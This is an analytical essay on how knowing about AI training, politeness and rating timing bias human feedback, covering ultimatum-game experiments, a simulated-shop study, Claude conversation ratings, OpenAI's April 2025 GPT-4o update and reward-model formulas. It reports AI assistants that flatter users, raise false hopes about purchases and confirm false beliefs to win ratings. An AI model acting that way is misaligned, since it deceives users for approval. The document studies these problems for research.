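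Rejecting an offer cost participants very little money. At the end, the software picked one round at random and paid the participant 5 per cent of what they had earned in it. Turning down $3 cost 15 cents, and only if the software picked that round. If all amounts were equally common, a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. The follow-up session paid 15 per cent instead of 5, so participants could gain if the AI had learned to make better offers.

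The people who knew they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group (t = 2.62, p = 0.01). The two groups did not differ significantly on fair offers (t = −0.55, p = 0.58), and the interaction between training and fairness was significant (F = 8.97, p = 0.003). Treiman and colleagues plot the acceptance rates without printing the percentages, but the test statistics allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. With groups of 110 and 103, a t of 2.62 corresponds to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the one training the AI would have rejected more unfair offers about 60 times in 100, ignoring ties, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

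These participants had a selfish reason to be strict, because they expected to face the AI later for higher stakes. In a second experiment, the researchers removed this reason for some participants. They told 127 people that they would meet the AI they had trained, and another 107 that only other participants would meet it. The 101 controls again heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the controls did (t = 4.67 for people training the AI for themselves and t = 4.99 for people training it for strangers, p < 0.001 for both). The two training groups didn't differ significantly (t = −0.39, p = 0.69).

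Converted in the same way, these effects are about 0.62 and 0.69 standard deviations. The group that expected to meet the AI received the same instructions as the training group in the first experiment, but the effect there was little more than half as large, so neither figure should be taken as definitive. Both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers this time (t = 3.55 and 2.08). Treiman and colleagues attribute this to the $4 offers, since the groups didn't differ at $5 or $6.

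### When the training stops, and when nobody reads the notice

A year later, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants again became stricter when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it.

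Treiman and colleagues added a return session, in which they told participants that this time their responses would not train an AI. People who had trained one before kept up the changed behaviour. The researchers conclude that it had become a habit, but some participants may instead have wanted to be consistent, or may not have believed that the training was over. Whatever the reason, a developer who first tells evaluators that they are training an AI and later asks for their personal taste shouldn't expect the second instruction to undo the effect of the first.

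In the 2023 experiments, the AI was learning to make offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), it was learning to respond to them, so a selfish person should accept low offers rather than reject them. If a participant expects to make proposals to this AI in a later session, accepting a $2 offer now earns her money and teaches the AI to accept $2 from her. Participants in three experiments rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

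The result is good evidence against calculated self-interest, but weaker evidence for intuition. A person can think hard about an unfair offer and still reject it because she wants AI systems to reject such offers too. Deliberation would lead her to accept only if her aim were money.

All these participants received the information whether they wanted it or not. Users of real products can typically skip such a notice, and Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied what happens then in *Opting In?*, which their CDM Lab listed as submitted in June 2026. In the first of two experiments, some participants could choose whether their responses would train an AI, and some could open an explanation of how the AI would use their data with future participants. Most agreed to the training, but most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about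 any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, a detailed explanation led to about the same reading time and change in behaviour as a brief one.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the information changes behaviour only when people engage with it. But participants chose whether to read it, and those who care about fairness may be both more curious about the AI and more inclined to reject unfair offers. If this self-selection fully explained the result, the people who skipped the explanation should have been more lenient than the uninformed group, which contained both types. They were not noticeably more lenient, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a small group of strict readers would hardly change the uninformed group's average.

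### Teaching, pleasing or being watched

The training groups in the 2023 experiments were told that their answers would train an AI, and they also saw a picture of a webcam on every round, at first with the words "Offer used to train AI" beside it. Treiman and colleagues intended the picture as a reminder, but a camera on the screen also suggests that somebody is watching. The control group saw no camera, so the experiments varied observation and AI training together, and their results can't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would require another group that sees the camera but isn't told about training.

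The 2026 paper provides indirect evidence that a vague sense of being observed is not enough to produce even part of the effect. People who agreed to the training without reading the explanation knew that an AI would learn from their responses, yet they behaved like people who had heard nothing. However, agreeing once is a much weaker reminder than a camera on all 24 rounds.

Self-interest explains little of the participants' strictness, since they were just as strict on behalf of strangers and stayed strict when leniency would have paid. Treiman and colleagues favour the view that people wanted to make the AI fair, which fits their strictness on behalf of strangers. It also fits the difference between readers and non-readers, because someone who wants to teach needs an idea of how the lesson will be used.

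The idea that participants were trying to teach the AI fits other results less well. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, reports that the effect was remarkably similar when the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. This also makes it less likely that participants were being strict for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. The strictness continued in the return session, when there was no longer any AI to teach. Kool said in the WashU article that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, without much thought about the future. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

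A participant who wanted to please the researchers would have behaved nearly the same way as one who wanted to teach the AI. Participants saw repeated unfair offers, each with a reminder that an AI was learning, so they could fairly easily guess that the study was about teaching fairness. An eager participant would reject such offers regardless of who would encounter the AI, and might do so again when the same researchers invited her back. The difference between readers and non-readers doesn't distinguish the two motives, because a participant has to notice the cue to act on either one.

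One result counts somewhat against eagerness to please as an explanation. The screen showed on every round whether the proposer was an AI or a person, a hint that the researchers expected a difference. Several earlier studies had found one, usually that people accept unfair offers from an AI more often, but these participants treated the two about equally. Treiman and colleagues suggest that demand characteristics may be weaker online, where participants may feel less obliged to respond differently. But even a participant eager to please couldn't have told from the screen which proposer to treat more leniently, whereas the reminder about training was easier to interpret.

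Concern for one's image would also produce this pattern, if participants thought that rejecting a mean offer looks principled rather than petty. This motive should be stronger when responses carry a name than when nobody can trace them, but the reported comparisons concern who would meet the AI, not who would see the responses. Treiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal in which people were more likely to cheat in a coin-tossing task when they reported to a machine than to a person. If people care less about how they look to a machine, the audience participants have in mind is more likely to be the researchers behind the webcam icon than the AI.

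### When a future group depends on the choices

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) got a different result in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. Their experiment used dictator games, in which one player chooses between two divisions of money and the other has no say. Participants first completed five tedious search tasks to earn points, so that they would feel the points were theirs. The dictator then made 30 choices. An algorithm used these to predict what she would choose in a thirty-first round and made that choice for her, with real payoffs for both players.

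All participants knew that the dictator's choices trained the algorithm, but some dictators also learned that their choices would provide training data for a pair of players in a future session. This made no difference to how they chose, and neither did giving the current players an extra payment that depended on the future pair's earnings. When this payment came with a 50 per cent chance that their own share and their partner's would be swapped, dictators chose the selfish option less often and more often accepted a loss to increase the total or reduce inequality. Klockmann and colleagues report that the change was too large to explain as maximising expected earnings, and suggest that uncertainty about one's own position makes people take a broader view.

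In the ultimatum game, people paid to protect strangers from an unfair AI, whereas these dictators apparently did nothing for strangers until their own position was at risk. Differences between the comparison groups explain part of this contradiction. Treiman's controls did not know of any AI training, while Klockmann's comparison group already knew that an algorithm was learning from its choices. If behaviour changes because people know they are training an AI, and they hardly consider who will be affected, both results make sense, as does the lack of a significant difference between training for oneself and training for strangers.

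This explanation fits poorly with the teaching account, since people trying to teach the AI should care who will face the result. It also doesn't clearly favour the wish to please as an explanation, because telling dictators about a future pair hints fairly plainly that generosity would be welcome, and they ignored the hint.

The games differ in other ways too. A responder can punish an insulting offer by rejecting it, but a dictator receives no offer to reject. The dictators' points were worth a cent each and the search tasks alone earned 1,200 of them, so generosity could cost more than the few cents at stake in the ultimatum game. Klockmann's participants knew that the algorithm would try to predict their own preferences as accurately as possible, while Treiman's didn't know how the AI would learn and could imagine that each rejection pushed it towards fairness.

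### From splitting money to comparing texts

In both the ultimatum game and preference labelling, an AI learns from how a person responds to what it offers. A responder in the game can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing, but an evaluator who dislikes both answers still has to reward one of them.

Another difference is that participants in the game gave up money, if only a few cents, each time they taught the AI a lesson. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher. An evaluator can usually choose the answer that teaches the better lesson without losing anything, unless a scoring system penalises her for it, so lessons might be more common in labelling than in the game. Evaluators may be less motivated to teach, though, because an answer that flatters a stranger about her cover letter is unlikely to make them as angry as a proposer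 who keeps $9 out of $10.

A developer can probably learn more from where the effect appeared in the game than from its size. Knowing about the training changed how people responded to unfair offers and, in one experiment, to the borderline offer of $4, but not to offers of $5 or $6, which few people have any reason to refuse. In labelling, the corresponding pairs are those in which an evaluator is drawn to one answer but approves of the other, such as praise and criticism, or a confident answer and one that admits doubt. The knowledge should change little when the evaluator likes the same answer she would teach, as in a choice between a correct recipe and one that leaves out the flour. No one in these experiments compared texts, so this is a prediction.

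The direction in which evaluators would change their answers is harder to predict. In the game, most people agree that $1 out of $10 is unfair, so they try to teach the AI the same thing. Treiman and colleagues warn that such agreement is unusual. People disagree, for example, about how to allocate kidneys fairly, since waiting time, age and urgency could all count. Evaluators may also disagree about what an assistant ought to learn. If one wants it to be blunter and another wants it to be kinder, their changes would partly cancel out. A shared distortion arises only where evaluators broadly agree, as they might about honesty or about caution with medical advice.

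Neither Treiman's experiments nor Klockmann's measured how knowing about the training affects preference labels. Dandekar and colleagues collected such labels, but they told every participant about the training, so their data can't show what difference telling them made. Commercial projects have the same problem, because professional evaluators know what the work is for. If this knowledge shifts their choices, it does so throughout the dataset, so comparing evaluators won't reveal the effect.

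Labels from ordinary users may differ from those of professional evaluators. A person who picks between two answers while trying to finish an email may have skipped the notice about training. Judging by the 2026 paper, she would then choose much as she would have without the notice. If a developer finds that users prefer warmer answers than professional evaluators do, the two groups may have different tastes, or they may have the same taste and only the professionals are thinking about what the AI will learn.

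### A lesson or a private preference

Whether a label chosen to teach the AI is distorted depends on which judgement the project wants to collect. Suppose an evaluator prefers a response that praises a cover letter, but picks the one that criticizes it because she thinks an assistant should be honest. Her label is distorted if the project wants her own taste, but it is exactly what the developer wants if the project asks how an assistant should treat its users.

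There is a good case for asking evaluators what the assistant should do rather than which answer they like. An evaluator who thinks about what it should do may correct for her own liking for flattery, and may later stand by her choice more firmly than she would her first impulse. She may also consider other people, which she has no reason to do if she is reporting only her own taste. For example, she may think of a user with less medical knowledge who would take a careless answer literally.

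But an evaluator who wants to teach the assistant, rather than just report what she likes, has to guess how it behaves now, how training will use her label and what other people need. If she believes that the assistant flatters too much, she may choose a critical answer to push it away from flattery, even when the criticism is wrong. Her label then reflects how much she thinks the assistant should change, but it trains the reward model to treat the wrong criticism as the better answer. If many evaluators compensate in the same way, the assistant can end up harsher than any of them wanted.

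People who know they are teaching an AI may also teach it things its developer doesn't want. Treiman and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to make racist, sexist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Paid evaluators have more to lose than anonymous pranksters, and a developer can check their work, but milder agendas, such as a general dislike of AI advice, are much harder to spot.

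Klockmann and colleagues argue more generally that most people are not ideal ethical models, so AI systems need explicit ethical rules or guidelines and shouldn't simply aggregate individual choices. This is a reason for a labelling project to state in its guideline what the assistant should learn and ask evaluators to apply it. The developer then makes that decision openly and others can criticise it, which is difficult when the decision consists of thousands of private views about what is good for other people. However, this approach loses whatever the evaluators know that the guideline's writer doesn't.

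Mixing the two kinds of label in one dataset is worse than using either kind alone. If half the evaluators report what they like and the other half report what they would teach the AI, the reward model learns a blend that measures neither, and the stored choices don't record which evaluators did which. The question "Which answer is better?" lets each evaluator decide which kind of label to give. Asking "Which answer would you rather receive?" or "Which answer should an assistant give to the person who wrote this?" at least tells them which kind the developer wants, though the driving experiments with reworded questions suggest that evaluators may not respond to the wording as intended.

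## Asking for ratings right after an interaction

An ordinary user asked for a rating right after an interaction is judging an answer she actually received, so she doesn't have to imagine which answer she would like. The job applicant with the cover letter, for example, reads the assistant's reply, and the product then asks her for a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a score. She knows better than any hired evaluator what she wanted. But the request comes from the assistant she is judging or from its maker, the exchange is still on her screen, and she may suspect that somebody will read her rating together with the conversation.

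Suppose an assistant praised a user's weak cover letter and she pressed thumbs-up. She may have found the praise empty but rated it kindly because criticism felt ungrateful. She may have sincerely liked the praise, then found it hollow when she reread it the next morning. Or she may have had no way of knowing the letter was weak until the employer turned her down. Only the first case is a demand effect, because she would have rated the praise differently if someone else had asked. The other two can mislead a developer even when users rate candidly.

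The evidence on politeness comes from laboratory and usability experiments older than today's chatbots. The evidence on the other two comes from a simulated shop and feedback on real products.

### Politeness to a computer

People give more positive and less varied answers when an interviewer asks about herself than when a third party asks the same question. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people are similarly polite to computers. In two studies with 30 participants each, people worked with a computer and then evaluated it on the same computer, on a different one or on paper. In the version with a talking computer, the computer tutored and tested participants, commented on their results and praised its own performance. Participants then answered 21 questions about how well it had done, using ten-point scales.

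Those who answered on the computer they were judging gave it higher ratings than the other two groups did, and their ratings varied less. The participants were experienced computer users, chosen because they would think it silly to be polite to a machine, and they insisted that they hadn't been. If they were sincere, a developer can't detect this kind of politeness by asking users about it.

The reduced variation may matter more than the higher average. If politeness adds half a point to every rating, a developer who only compares answers is unaffected. But suppose a user would candidly give a poor answer 2 points out of 5 and a good one 4, and politeness raises these to 3.5 and 4.5. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, and on a thumbs scale both answers may get a thumbs-up.

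With only about ten people in each of three groups, the studies are better evidence that the effect existed than of its size. Participants who moved to another machine also had a short pause and a change of scene, which may have made them more detached, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of which machine asked. And people feel more pressure to agree with a computer that has just praised itself than they do when rating a reply with a pair of small icons under it.

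It is unclear how far the politeness result applies to chatbots. Their fluent, responsive conversation should make them easier to treat as people, but people who use one every day may have lost any inhibition about criticising it. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz used structured text conversations to challenge the broader claim that people treat computers as they treat each other. They studied how people behave during a conversation, not how they rate it afterwards, so their result is not a direct failure to replicate the politeness studies. It is still a good reason to test whether politeness inflates a given product's ratings before correcting for it.

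### Choosing the interviewer's version

People can also be polite to the person who made a product. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!"*, measured this with a task close to preference labelling. They interviewed 250 auto rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute, all men in Bangalore. An interviewer showed each man a 21-second music video on two phones, said that one phone used "my new player", and asked for his honest opinion on which video looked better or whether they looked the same.

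In the first experiment, the phones and videos were identical. Of 200 participants, 103 preferred the interviewer's version, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Among those who chose, 72 per cent favoured the interviewer's version. If ties had not been allowed, the other 56 would have had to choose too. The interviewer's version would then have won 66 per cent of all choices if those 56 had split evenly, or 72 per cent if the cue had swayed them as much as it did the others.

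The preference was strongest among drivers interviewed by a foreign researcher through a translator, who split 35 to 7. Drivers interviewed by a local researcher split 19 to 9. Students split 25 to 11 with the foreign interviewer and 24 to 14 with the local one. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant, and neither was the preference in either of the local interviewer's groups alone.

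In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 pixels and halving its frame rate. The interviewer then told participants that the worse version was hers. A comparison group saw the same two videos without hearing that either was hers.

| Participants (50 per row) | Who claimed the worse video | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
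|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

Fewer than one in ten had preferred the video when nobody claimed it, but more than half of the drivers told the foreign interviewer that they preferred it. This time the difference between the two interviewers was significant. The students, who were much closer to the interviewers in status and more used to such technology, mostly resisted, but one in five still chose the worse video.

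Politeness may not explain all of this. The interviewers called the player "new" as well as "mine", so some participants may have expected it to be better and seen what they expected. This can't explain the difference between the interviewers, because they used the same script. But the foreign interviewer always came to the drivers with a translator, so those participants faced two people instead of one.

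Online evaluators have no interviewer standing beside them, and the social distance is usually less obvious. But the same cue is present whenever they can tell which answer comes from the client's new model, whether from a label on the screen or a familiar writing style. The students' results are probably the better guide to these cases, and they suggest that the cue matters most when the two answers are about equally good.

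### When the user can't know how the advice turns out

The value of advice often depends on what happens after the user follows it. A rating given at the end of the conversation can only record what the user expects to happen, and the assistant has just influenced those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this pushes training in a harmful direction, because an assistant rewarded for immediate ratings learns to make users optimistic whether or not the optimism is justified.

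Liang and colleagues studied this mainly in a simulated online shop. A customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which of three sets meets it. They define the customer's true utility as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that fails the requirement. If the purchase meets it, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. If the cheapest 8K set costs $1,438 and she buys another for $1,860, her utility is 0.77.

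Now suppose that the specification of the cheapest set doesn't mention its resolution, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that it is 8K. The expected utility of buying it is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6.$$

If the chatbot assures her that the set is 8K and raises her own estimate to 95 per cent, she expects

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9$$

and rates the conversation accordingly. Had the chatbot admitted that it didn't know, she would have been less pleased at that moment and better off later.

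The researchers trained two versions of a small open model. One received feedback straight after the conversation and the purchase decision, while the other received it after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the requirement. A larger language model played the customer and gave all the feedback used in training. Liang and colleagues say the simulation doesn't need to be very accurate, because the chatbot's sales talk can't influence it, so the chatbot gains nothing from raising false hopes.

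They then recruited 200 people, who each shopped with one of the two versions. Participants talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
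|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one served them far worse. The early ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47).

The fall in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who rates a service, hears that the purchase was a mistake and is asked to rate it again can tell that the researchers expect a lower score. Orne described a similar problem with tests taken before and after a treatment. But the argument that people didn't know the service's true utility when they first rated it doesn't depend on the second rating. An item's features and price determine its true utility, and the early ratings didn't reflect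 a large difference in it.

Politeness can't easily explain that failure, since the same study collected ratings of both chatbots in the same way. The results also don't show satisfaction fading on its own, because the whole study took about five minutes and the ratings fell only after participants received new information.

### Conversations that users rate highly and may regret

Real users' ratings show a similar pattern, though the cause is less certain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to leave users with false beliefs about reality, or with value judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. In the more serious examples, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that people were conspiring against him, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote messages to a love interest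 that users seemed to send word for word.

To analyse ratings, the four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out interactions with negligible relevance, and Claude Opus 4.5 classified the rest. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers found this pattern for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and in every subject area.

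Conversations received clearly fewer thumbs-up than average when they contained signs that users had already been harmed through distorted actions or value judgements. For example, some users had sent a message the assistant wrote for them and come back to say that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave more thumbs-up than average. Most of them kept those beliefs, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied.

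This pattern fits well with the explanation that users rate advice highly when they don't know its outcome. Users who had seen how the advice turned out rated it poorly, while those who hadn't seen the outcome, or didn't recognise it, rated it highly. However, the low ratings partly result from the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, and someone who writes that she regrets taking the advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also had only one rating of each conversation and couldn't follow a user's opinion over time, so their data are compatible with fading satisfaction but can't demonstrate it.

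The study provides little evidence about whether politeness affects ratings, because the product always asked for the rating. General politeness would raise the ratings of all conversations and leave the comparison unchanged. Politeness could still contribute if the users in these conversations were unusually polite. Some of them treated the assistant as a romantic partner or called it "Master", and they may well have hesitated to press thumbs-down. A simpler explanation is that the users liked the responses, since many had asked for this kind of confirmation or instruction.

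Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a model trained on preference data shows the same preference. They wrote 360 artificial prompts meant to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best. Selecting by its scores didn't change the share of disempowering replies much, so the reward model neither reproduced the preference seen in the thumbs ratings nor corrected for it.

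### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT is the best-known case in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fed directly into training. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. The updated assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

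OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

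Ratings also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. It first tested the new version on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. The results suggested that these users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the users' signals over the testers' impressions. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both in training the model and in evaluating it for release, so a bias in them could affect both stages.

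OpenAI's account is good evidence that thumbs ratings can reward agreeable answers and that a developer can act on them without noticing the problem. It doesn't explain why users pressed thumbs-up. They may have been polite to the assistant, but they may just as well have enjoyed the flattery and rated it sincerely. Usage patterns would help distinguish these explanations, because people don't return to a product the next day out of politeness, but OpenAI didn't report them separately. It also didn't publish a comparison with a model trained on the same update without the thumbs signal. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and the update had also changed how the model handled memory and newer data.

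### Varying who asks and when

Nass and colleagues varied who asked for the rating, but the timing differed only by a short walk. Liang and colleagues varied the timing and what people knew, but the request always came from the same study. An experiment that varies both who asks and when could separate politeness from the other causes. It would randomly assign users, before they start a conversation, to one of four groups, with either the assistant or an independent survey firm asking for the rating, either immediately or a week later.

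The table shows invented average ratings on a five-point scale for five possible results.

| Explanation | Assistant, at once | Survey firm, at once | Assistant, after a week | Survey firm, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting politeness | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Politeness that wears off | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Fading satisfaction or bad outcomes | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Lasting politeness plus fading satisfaction or bad outcomes | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
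| No measurable effect | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The second row shows why a developer needs all four groups. The survey firm's ratings didn't fall, so users' opinion of the advice hadn't changed. The assistant's ratings fell from 4.2 to 3.8 because users had become less reluctant to criticise it. A developer that had compared only the assistant's immediate and later ratings might have concluded that users had learned the advice was bad.

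When ratings fall by the same amount regardless of who asks, the design can't distinguish fading satisfaction from bad outcomes. The developer could ask in the later survey whether the user has learned how things turned out. If the job applicant's rating drops before she hears from the employer, the employer's decision probably didn't cause the drop. But people who have heard back may differ from those who haven't, so it would be better to tell a random half of participants the outcome. This is easy in a simulated shop but seldom possible with a real application.

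Politeness may affect ratings even if the averages are equal in all four groups. Users may assume that the survey firm works for the assistant's maker and be equally kind to both. Politeness could also raise the ratings of bad answers only, which a developer might miss if most answers are good. For training, the more useful measure is the gap in ratings between two versions of the assistant, such as one that flatters and one that criticises, calculated separately for each group. If the flattering version leads by 0.5 points when the assistant asks for the rating and by 0.1 when the survey firm does, most of its lead depends on who is asking.

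A rating request could also lower scores, because a user annoyed by the interruption may give the assistant a lower score than she would report to the survey firm.

Missing answers are the main practical problem. Nearly everyone can answer a question on the screen, but many people ignore an email a week later. If satisfied users are more likely to reply, the later ratings will be too high and can hide a real decline. The developer should compare the groups' response rates and, where possible, check whether the people who answered in each group had similar conversations.

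### Thumbs in a product and paid ratings

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are voluntary and few users give them, so the results depend on which users do. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 1 per cent of the satisfied users and 4 per cent of the dissatisfied ones give a rating. The developer receives 7 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, so only 37 per cent of the ratings are positive although 70 per cent of the users are satisfied. The mix of conversations that users rate can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, users have fewer simple failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback.

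In a product, a user who doesn't want to criticise the assistant can skip the rating. Politeness may therefore lead to missing thumbs-down ratings rather than false thumbs-up ratings, and the missing ratings don't appear in the stored data. Feeling observed may also discourage users from rating. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, and someone who knows this may prefer not to rate a conversation about her marriage.

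Paying participants to rate every session solves much of this problem of missing answers, but it gives them more reason to think about who will read their ratings. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues is fairly typical. The researchers admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent on earlier tasks and paid them $1.10 for about five minutes. Participants had to explain their ratings in two sentences, and the researchers excluded anyone whose reasons they found inadequate. Such checks keep out careless participants, but they also make the others aware that somebody will assess their answers, and dissatisfied participants still have to give a rating.

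Paid participants also usually have less at stake. The buyer of an imaginary television learns its resolution only if the researchers reveal it, and a wrong answer does her no harm. The job applicant will find out for herself whether her letter worked, but by then she has little reason to go back to the conversation and change her thumbs-up.

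## Working out the effect on the reward model

If evaluators lean towards the answer they think the project wants, how much this matters depends on how training uses their labels. Nobody has traced a demand effect from a group of evaluators to a finished assistant, but each stage of training has a formula, so a developer can calculate what a shift of a given size would do. The formulas describe idealised training, and the relevant experiments tested reward models and existing preference data rather than evaluators who had picked up a cue.

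### Chance errors and a shared shift

A user asks whether she can take two painkillers together. Answer A is cautious and sends her to a pharmacist, while answer B gives her the doses. Suppose that 40 per cent of all possible evaluators would choose A if nothing hinted at what the developer wanted, and that a hint raises this to 60 per cent. The share in a sample of $n$ labels is then

$$\text{observed share} = 0.40 + 0.20 + \text{chance error},$$

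where the chance error is typically about $0.49/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 labels that comes to 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 labels to half a point. The 0.20 has no $n$ in it. It is as large after 10,000 labels as after 100, and the developer has become very sure of the wrong figure.

Collecting more labels doesn't reduce the effect of careless clicks either, but these clicks can't turn a minority into a majority. If a fifth of the evaluators click at random, the share of labels favouring A only moves from 40 to 42 per cent.

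### How the shift becomes part of the score

The Bradley–Terry formula is easier to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share who choose an answer divided by the share who don't. Let $s$ be the score an answer would earn from the target judgement alone. Let $x$ be 1 if the answer has the feature that evaluators think the developer wants, such as caution, and 0 if it hasn't. If the cue adds a shift $\delta$ in favour of that feature, then

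$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ chosen})}{P(B \text{ chosen})} = (s_A - s_B) + \delta\,(x_A - x_B).$$

When only A is cautious, the right-hand side is $s_A - s_B + \delta$. When both answers are cautious, or neither is, the shift cancels.

Suppose the reward model gives every answer the reward $r = s + \delta x$. The difference between two rewards then equals the right-hand side for every pair, so the predicted probabilities match the observed shares exactly. The only other rewards that fit as well are these same rewards with a constant added to all of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove the general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model, if the Bradley–Terry formula can describe the choices, the fitted difference in reward is the log-odds of the choice.

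The reward model therefore learns $\delta$ as if it were quality, and more labels from the same project can't separate the two. The usual check of a reward model, which compares its predictions with labels held back from training, can't separate them either, because those labels also contain the shift.

In the painkiller example, a 40 per cent share for A corresponds to log-odds of $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.405$. A shift of 0.8 raises this to 0.395, which corresponds to a share of $1/(1+e^{-0.395})$, or about 60 per cent. The majority now favours the cautious answer, and the reward model scores it 0.395 above the direct one when it should have scored it 0.405 below.

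The value 0.8 is invented, but earlier experiments produced shifts of the same order. In the driving game, rewording the question to favour the points rule moved the log-odds by about 0.4, and showing the points on screen moved them by about 1.2. When the interviewers in Bangalore claimed one of two identical videos as their own, respondents who expressed a preference favoured it with log-odds of 0.9. None of the participants compared texts, so the size of $\delta$ in a real labelling project remains unknown.

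### From the reward to the assistant's answers

In the last stage of training, the developer doesn't let the assistant chase high rewards without limit. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, and an assistant that moves too far from its starting point can find odd answers that score well by mistake. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the assistant as it was before this stage. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$, training maximises the average of

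$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

over the assistant's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference model. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a large $\beta$ penalises drift strongly and a small one permits more aggressive pursuit of reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives step by step and credits to Rafailov and colleagues. The best possible assistant multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two answers, the rescaling drops out:

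$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

Since the reward difference contains $\delta$, the cue alone multiplies the odds of A by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The table continues the painkiller example, assuming that the reference model gives only these two answers, equally often.

| β | Share of cautious answers without the cue | Share with the cue | Factor by which the cue multiplies the odds |
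|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 3,000 |

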